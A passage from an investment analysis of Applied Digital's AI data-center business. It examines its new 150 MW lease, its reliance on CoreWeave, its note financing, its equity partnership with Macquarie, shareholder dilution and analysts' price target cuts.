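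The same cap would apply to the new tenant. If it went bankrupt just as the rent began, the $5.4 billion of contracted revenue would become a claim for about $0.8 billion. This is another reason a parent's guarantee matters. The cap limits claims against the bankrupt company, so if only a subsidiary fails, a solvent parent that guaranteed the lease generally still owes the full amount.

Most of what Applied Digital could recover would come from leasing the building again. The November lease is encouraging, since the new tenant agreed to pay about 9% more per MW on average than CoreWeave does. But CoreWeave is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak or lenders have stopped funding it. Other neoclouds would probably be giving up space at the same time, so Applied Digital could have to find a tenant in a very weak market.

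### What the 75% figure is worth

In June, Applied Digital said about 70% of its contracted revenue came from investment-grade tenants. Stenlund reported that the new lease raised the share to about 75%. Both figures are consistent with the share of contracted revenue left after excluding CoreWeave's $11.0 billion, which was 70% in June and 74% in November.

It also shows that Applied Digital has been fairly cautious about what it counts. If CoreWeave pays the same rent for each megawatt, the subsidiary whose debt is rated A3 now holds leases worth about $5.5 billion. Counting those as investment grade would have raised the June figure to about 85%. In July, Applied Digital said it had agreed in principle to move another CoreWeave lease, for 150 MW, to a subsidiary once that subsidiary had an investment-grade rating. Counting that lease too would raise the November figure to about 97%, but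 Applied Digital would have no new tenant and would depend just as much on CoreWeave's business.

The rise to 75% doesn't make any of CoreWeave's rent safer. CoreWeave still owes $11.0 billion, and its share has fallen only because the total is larger. The new tenant's rent also won't help until payments start in 2028, and CoreWeave's most pressing debt problems are likely to come before then.

Applied Digital may have become more dependent on one tenant. The Delta Forge tenant already accounted for $20.2 billion in June, or 56% of the total. The table shows how the November lease changes that tenant's share, depending on who signed it.

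| Who the November tenant is | Delta Forge tenant's share | Polaris Forge 2 tenant's share | New tenant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Delta Forge tenant | 62% | 12% | — |
| The Polaris Forge 2 tenant | 49% | 25% | — |
| A new customer | 49% | 12% | 13% |

A highly rated company that pays 62% of the rent is unlikely to go bankrupt, but it would have a lot of bargaining power. It could press for lower rent when its leases come up for renewal, or slow its expansion and leave Applied Digital with unused sites prepared for more buildings. A new customer would reduce that risk, and would be better news for shareholders than the same lease with the Delta Forge tenant.

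Investors have reasons to believe the description even without a name. A false statement about the tenant's credit would expose Applied Digital to fraud claims, and it would be hard to hide from lenders, who can read the lease in confidence. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital's AI Infrastructure Financing Model* argues that the company's whole approach depends on tenants that lenders are willing to back. Lenders have already accepted one unnamed tenant by buying $2.15 billion of notes to fund Polaris Forge 2. Those notes pay 6.75% interest, compared with 9.25% on earlier notes that rely on CoreWeave's rent. Investors will get a similar check on the new tenant when Applied Digital borrows to build that tenant's data center.

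## Borrowing costs, outside equity and analysts' price targets

The interest rate on Applied Digital's next loans probably matters more to its shareholders than the November lease. The company still has to borrow roughly $10 billion to finish the buildings it has leased, including the new one. Its latest notes pay 7% and its most expensive ones pay 9.25%. On $10 billion, that difference is about $230 million a year, while the whole base term of the new lease has a net value of about $260 million at a 10% discount rate. Lenders and an outside investor, Macquarie Asset Management, also get their share of the rent before shareholders do.

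### From a signed lease to a finished building

Applied Digital pays for a data center in stages, starting with equity. Before a tenant signs, the company spends its own cash on the site and can draw on a revolving credit line, which works like a large overdraft. It reported in July that lenders had committed $430 million to this line, which runs until May 2029.

Macquarie can invest in a data center once it has a tenant, on terms set out in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2025). Until April 2028, Applied Digital has to offer Macquarie the chance to invest in each new AI data center. If Macquarie accepts, it puts in $2.25 million per MW and Applied Digital puts in $0.75 million per MW, minus anything Applied Digital has already spent on the project. For a 150 MW building, that comes to $337.5 million from Macquarie and $112.5 million from Applied Digital. The total of $450 million is a quarter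 of the building's estimated construction cost of $1.8 billion.

Applied Digital's own contribution can be much larger than that. By the end of September 2025, it had put more than $990 million of equity into Polaris Forge 1, or about $2.5 million for each of the campus's 400 MW.

A bridge loan can keep construction going until the company arranges longer-term debt. In the spring, Goldman Sachs led a $300 million bridge loan for the fourth building at Polaris Forge 1, and Applied Digital repaid it in June by selling notes. On 23 November, the company announced a 364-day bridge loan, also for $300 million. The new loan supports Delta Forge 1, not the building for the new lease.

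Most of the money comes from project financing, which is debt secured by one site and its lease and repaid from that site's rent. Prior reported that buyers of the June notes have first claim on substantially all the assets of the subsidiaries that own the building. Applied Digital also guaranteed that it would finish the building. Project financing is meant to protect the rest of the company if one site fails, but this guarantee leaves the parent with the risk of cost overruns until construction ends.

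Funding for the new building will follow the same order, with equity first and project financing later, according to International Business Times. The company says it has already put in the initial equity but does not say how much. At the partnership's standard rates, the full amount would be $450 million.

### The notes so far

Applied Digital has sold three large issues of notes for its AI data centers. The details of the first come from Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented the company.

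| Sold | Amount | Interest rate | Price, as a share of face value | Due | What the notes fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | 97% | 2030 | Two buildings at Polaris Forge 1 (250 MW) |
| March 2026 | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | 98% | 2031 | Polaris Forge 2 (200 MW) |
| June 2026 | $1.59 billion | 7% | 100% | 2031 | The fourth building at Polaris Forge 1 (150 MW) |

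Applied Digital received less for the first two issues than it has to repay, so they cost more than their stated interest rates. Including the discount, it pays about 10% a year on the November 2025 notes and 7.2% on the March notes. This made the June notes the cheapest of the three, even though they depend on rent from CoreWeave.

The November 2025 notes also depend on CoreWeave's rent, so the tenant can't explain why Applied Digital's interest rate was about three percentage points lower by June. By then, its first building had been open for about eight months, and lenders were probably more confident about AI in general. Lenders can lose that confidence, as the sharp rise in CoreWeave's bond yields in the autumn showed. Applied Digital's next notes will rely on a tenant with a much better credit rating, which should help, but lenders will also consider what they could earn on other AI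 debt.

At the end of May, Applied Digital had $5.0 billion of debt. Adding the June notes and subtracting the bridge loan they repaid gives about $6.3 billion. International Business Times put the debt at 124.2% of the company's market value, but that figure seems to be out of date. With $6.3 billion of debt, it implies a share price just under $17, about where the shares stood on 12 November. At the $14.44 share price given in the same article, the debt was about 143% of market value, and at the previous Friday's close it was about 180%.

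### Interest and rent in the latest quarter

In the quarter to the end of August, Applied Digital had $113.1 million of interest expense and only $65.8 million of base rent, according to Scott. The gap is less alarming than it looks because the two figures cover different buildings. Interest at the stated rates on all three issues of notes comes to about $114 million for the quarter, almost exactly the reported expense. Those notes fund 600 MW, but only 175 MW was open by the end of the quarter.

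Comparing the rent with the interest on the November 2025 notes alone is fairer, because those notes fund the buildings that are already open or partly open. That interest is about $54 million a quarter. Once both buildings are fully open, their rent should average about $115 million a quarter, roughly twice the interest.

Applied Digital has to pay interest long before it collects much rent. In the quarter to May, its net interest expense was only $10.6 million, partly because it was earning interest on $4.2 billion of cash. But it spent about $2.07 billion on construction and equipment in the next quarter, and its interest income will shrink as it spends the rest.

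### The spread between rent and interest

Cummins described on CNBC a spread between yields in the low double digits and borrowing at around 7%. The new lease fits that description in its first year, when its estimated yield on cost is 11.7%. Borrowing at 7% would leave a spread of 4.7 percentage points, while borrowing at 9.25% would leave about 2.5 points, or about half as much.

How much interest the building has to cover also depends on how much the company borrows. The table shows three possibilities.

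| Assumption | Debt | Yearly interest at 7% | Yearly interest at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion building with $450 million of equity | $1.35 billion | $94.5 million | $124.9 million |
| The same amount as the June notes | $1.59 billion | $111.3 million | $147.1 million |
| $2.5 billion building with 70% debt | $1.75 billion | $122.5 million | $161.9 million |

The middle row is probably the most realistic because the June notes also fund a 150 MW building. The notes and $450 million of equity would provide $2.04 billion, enough to cover $1.8 billion of construction and about $170 million of interest over 18 months, with about $70 million left for fees and reserves. The last row is a pessimistic case, since $2.5 billion is nearly $17 million per MW, well above the company's usual range of $11 million to $13 million. Interest would then equal 41% of the $300 million average rent if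 the rate were 7%, and 54% if it were 9.25%.

The company would have less cash left in the early years than these percentages suggest, because rent probably starts at about $231 million and rises over time. After operating costs, that leaves about $210 million in the first year. With $1.59 billion of debt, the company would have $99 million left after interest at 7%, or $63 million at 9.25%.

It also has to repay the principal. If it repays principal and interest in equal yearly payments over the 18-year lease, $1.59 billion of debt would require $158 million a year at 7%, leaving $52 million in the first year, or $185 million at 9.25%, leaving $26 million. In the pessimistic case, with $1.75 billion of debt, only $36 million would be left at 7%, or $7 million at 9.25%.

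If the building opened six months late, another half-year of interest on $1.59 billion would cost $56 million at 7% or $74 million at 9.25%, and Macquarie's dividends would add about $26 million. Even at the lower rate, the total would exceed the first year's $52 million.

Cummins also described the spread as "locked in." The rent is, but the notes come due in 2030 and 2031 and the leases run into the 2040s, so Applied Digital will have to refinance most of its debt long before the leases end. It could get better terms then, because an open building with a paying tenant is safer to lend against than a construction site. But if interest rates are high at that point, the spread will shrink, because the rent won't rise to cover the extra interest.

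### What Macquarie receives

Macquarie committed only an initial $900 million to the "$5 billion equity partnership" with Applied Digital when the deal closed in October 2025, and obtained the right to invest up to $4.1 billion more (Macquarie, 2025). It can turn down any new project, and Applied Digital would then have to find the equity elsewhere.

Macquarie has almost certainly used its right to invest more in Applied Digital's data center subsidiary. Applied Digital's accounts record outside investors' stakes in the subsidiary as "redeemable noncontrolling interest." This rose from $517 million at the end of November 2025 to $923 million three months later, and to $1.96 billion by the end of May 2026. The May figure was more than twice Macquarie's initial commitment. It also exceeded the $1.72 billion book value of the ordinary shareholders' equity.

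Macquarie mainly holds preferred units in the subsidiary, which resemble expensive debt. Under the October 2025 terms, it receives:

- **A dividend of 12.75% a year.** It compounds twice a year, and the subsidiary can add it to what it owes instead of paying cash until October 2035. The rate rises in steps from 2030, to at most 16.75%. It also rises if the average interest rate on certain debt goes above 8.75%.
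- **A minimum return.** Macquarie must receive at least 1.8 times what it invested, including the value of its ordinary stake.
- **Up to 15% of the subsidiary's common units.** These cost Macquarie nothing extra and give it a share of whatever is left after the preferred units have received their due.
- **Priority.** After lenders, spare cash goes first to Macquarie's dividends and then towards its minimum return. Only after that do the holders of common units, including Applied Digital, share in it.

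There are exceptions to this order. For example, Applied Digital can take out certain payments when it completes or refinances a project.

The minimum return makes it expensive to buy Macquarie out early. The subsidiary can buy it out from April 2028, around the time the new building should open. Buying out a $337.5 million investment then would cost at least $607.5 million, plus 120% of the value of Macquarie's common units. The 20% premium on the common units falls to 12.5% in October 2029 and disappears a year later. From October 2032, Macquarie can require the subsidiary to start a sale process to fund Macquarie's repayment.

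The terms had improved for Applied Digital since the partners first agreed to them. In January 2025, Macquarie was to receive the full 15% of the common equity at the outset, and the subsidiary could not have bought out that stake for five years (Macquarie, 2025). By October, the initial stake had fallen to 7.5% and the wait to about two and a half years. Applied Digital had signed its CoreWeave leases in the meantime, which probably strengthened its negotiating position.

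The partnership already reduces what common stockholders earn. In the quarter to August, the company's total net loss was $184.1 million, but the loss attributed to common stockholders was $237.1 million (Pawar, 2026, *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*). Most of the $53 million difference was probably Macquarie's return. The $53 million did not necessarily leave the company, because Applied Digital can add Macquarie's dividends to Macquarie's claim instead of paying them in cash while the buildings are under construction.

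### Who gets the $5.4 billion

These terms allow a rough estimate of how the rent from the new lease is split. The table assumes that the building carries $1.59 billion of debt, repaid in equal yearly payments over 18 years, and that Macquarie invested $337.5 million in November 2026. All cash left after the debt payments goes to Macquarie until its preferred units are paid off. After that, Macquarie gets 15% of the remaining cash and Applied Digital gets the rest.

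| Recipient | With debt at 7% | With debt at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Lenders | $2.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Macquarie | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Applied Digital | $1.0 billion | nothing |

At a 7% borrowing cost, Applied Digital's shareholders would receive about 18% of the contracted revenue, but the first payment would not come until around 2039. They would still earn a reasonable return of roughly 14% a year because Applied Digital would have put in only $112.5 million. At 9.25%, the cash left after debt payments would be too small to cover Macquarie's dividends for many years. Macquarie's claim would keep growing, and the subsidiary would still owe it money when the base term ended.

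Applied Digital would probably do better than this. Once the building is open, the company could borrow against it at a lower rate and use some of the money to buy out Macquarie, preferably after 2030, when the buyout premium no longer applies. It could also repay less of the debt during the lease if lenders expected the tenant to renew. Macquarie's units cover several projects, so a more profitable building could make up for a weaker one.

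Still, the difference between the two columns gives investors good reason to care so much about interest rates. A rise of 2.25 percentage points adds interest equal to less than a tenth of the rent, but that interest comes out of the small part of the rent that would otherwise reach shareholders.

### The 800 MW that still needs funding

The three issues of notes cover 600 MW at Polaris Forge 1 and 2. The rest of the capacity under contract in early November was the 810 MW at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2 that Applied Digital had leased to one hyperscaler in the spring. This is very likely the roughly 800 MW that Cummins said still needed financing. The November lease adds another 150 MW.

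Applied Digital's June notes raised $10.6 million per MW. At that rate, the spring leases would need about $8.6 billion of debt and the new building $1.6 billion more. The company expects to arrange the remaining financing for Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027. Those two campuses would need about $6.4 billion, more than all the notes it has sold so far.

The company has a good record of selling debt, with $6.1 billion of notes sold within about eight months. Take-or-pay leases from an investment-grade tenant will back the next notes, and such a tenant's promise to pay for 15 years is about the best security available in this industry. The new lease may also help a little with the spring projects, because it shows lenders that other tenants would pay higher rents for the space if the original one left.

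The company's other reply, that it has already put in the initial equity for the new building, is less reassuring. At the partnership's standard rates, equity would provide only about 22% of the total funding, and the rest still depends on the debt market in 2027. The initial equity does make borrowing easier, because lenders usually want to see equity in a project before they lend.

Higher interest rates are probably a bigger risk than a refusal to lend. If the whole $10.2 billion were borrowed at 9.25% instead of 7%, the extra interest would be about $0.76 a share each year. If the company could refinance after five years, the extra interest until then would have a present value of about $2.90 a share at a 10% discount rate. That is nearly a quarter of the closing price on 24 November, and about four times the $0.73 that the shares had gained since the Friday before the lease.

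### Dilution

Applied Digital could borrow less if it sold more shares, but that would reduce each existing share's claim on the company. The number of shares has already grown quickly.

| Date | Shares outstanding |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | 224.9 million |
| 31 May 2026 | 287.9 million |
| 28 July 2026 | 291.5 million |
| 31 August 2026 | 297.1 million |
| 23 November 2026 | about 303 million |

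Someone who owned 1% of Applied Digital in May 2025 and bought no more shares owned about 0.74% by November 2026. Only part of this dilution came from raising money for construction. In the year to May 2026, the company raised $196.4 million by issuing common stock and recorded $220.1 million of stock-based pay. Much of that pay came from new awards connected with the separation of the cloud business and from a growing workforce.

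The fall in the share price has made issuing new shares a much more expensive way to raise money. Applied Digital's own portion of the equity for the three spring leases is about $608 million at $0.75 million per MW, though it may have paid some of this already. Raising the full amount at the 24 November closing price of $12.22 would take about 50 million new shares, or 16% of the total. At the mid-June price of $46.38, it would have taken 13 million.

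This makes Macquarie's money look less expensive than its 12.75% dividend suggests. Macquarie invests in the subsidiary, so Applied Digital doesn't have to issue shares at a low price to fund most of a project's equity. Macquarie also received warrants, which give it the right to buy 2.4 million new shares at $8.29 each, but these cover less than 1% of the company.

But the partnership also dilutes shareholders, because the outside investors' claim comes ahead of the ordinary shares. Macquarie's preferred units have a fixed cost, so shareholders keep most of the extra profit if the company's buildings are very profitable, but the units could absorb most of the profit if it is modest. Selling shares would spread good and bad results more evenly.

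### Why analysts cut their price targets

Two brokers lowered their price targets for Applied Digital within a day of the lease. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should trade at, usually in about a year. Lucid Capital cut its target from $83 to $40 on 23 November and kept its Buy rating. Roth Capital cut its target from $35 to $28 the next day, but said the lease's higher rent per megawatt supported its long-held view of where the company's rents were heading.

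Lucid halved its price target on the day Applied Digital signed the $5.4 billion lease. At least part of the cut was probably overdue, because the old target was more than seven times the previous Friday's closing price. The lease also came after a sell-off in which investors had become more worried about borrowing. Roth welcomed the rent but still thought the shares were worth less than before.

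Lucid's new target is 227% above the 24 November close, and Roth's is 129% above it. Analysts' targets tend to be optimistic, and a Buy rating is little indication of how confident an analyst is. The gap between the two targets is more informative, because it shows how much analysts can disagree about a company that has so much debt and has collected so little rent so far.

A rough estimate for the whole company shows where the disagreement could come from. Once every leased building is open, net operating income should be about $2.3 billion a year. Interest on the existing notes is about $470 million a year. The next $10.2 billion of debt would add about $710 million in annual interest at 7%, or $940 million at 9.25%. If Macquarie invests in every project at the standard rate, the dividends it receives would be about $400 million a year.

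| Interest rate on the new debt | Left for shareholders each year | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | about $700 million | about $2.30 |
| 9.25% | about $460 million | about $1.50 |

These figures leave out debt repayments, head-office costs and taxes and assume no new shares, so the true amounts would be lower. Even so, both targets look possible. At 7% interest, Roth's $28 is about 12 times the yearly amount per share, and Lucid's $40 is about 17 times. The 24 November price was about five times that amount, which suggests investors expected higher interest rates, delays or more dilution.

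Scott's comparison with sales is less useful because it ignores debt and counts revenue from low-margin fit-out work. At Monday's close, the shares traded at 4.1 times the next year's expected revenue, below their three-year average of 11, which makes them look cheap, but the company's debt has grown greatly over those three years. In the quarter to August, base rent was only 19% of its $341.9 million of revenue.

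Lucid's price target implies a valuation of about six times the revenue analysts expect for the fiscal year ending in May 2028. As Scott argues, reaching it would depend mainly on rent arriving on schedule, since six times revenue is well below the shares' past average. The new lease can add almost nothing to that year's revenue, because its first capacity is due in the first half of 2028. Analysts expect the company to keep making losses through fiscal 2029, when the new tenant should already be paying rent.
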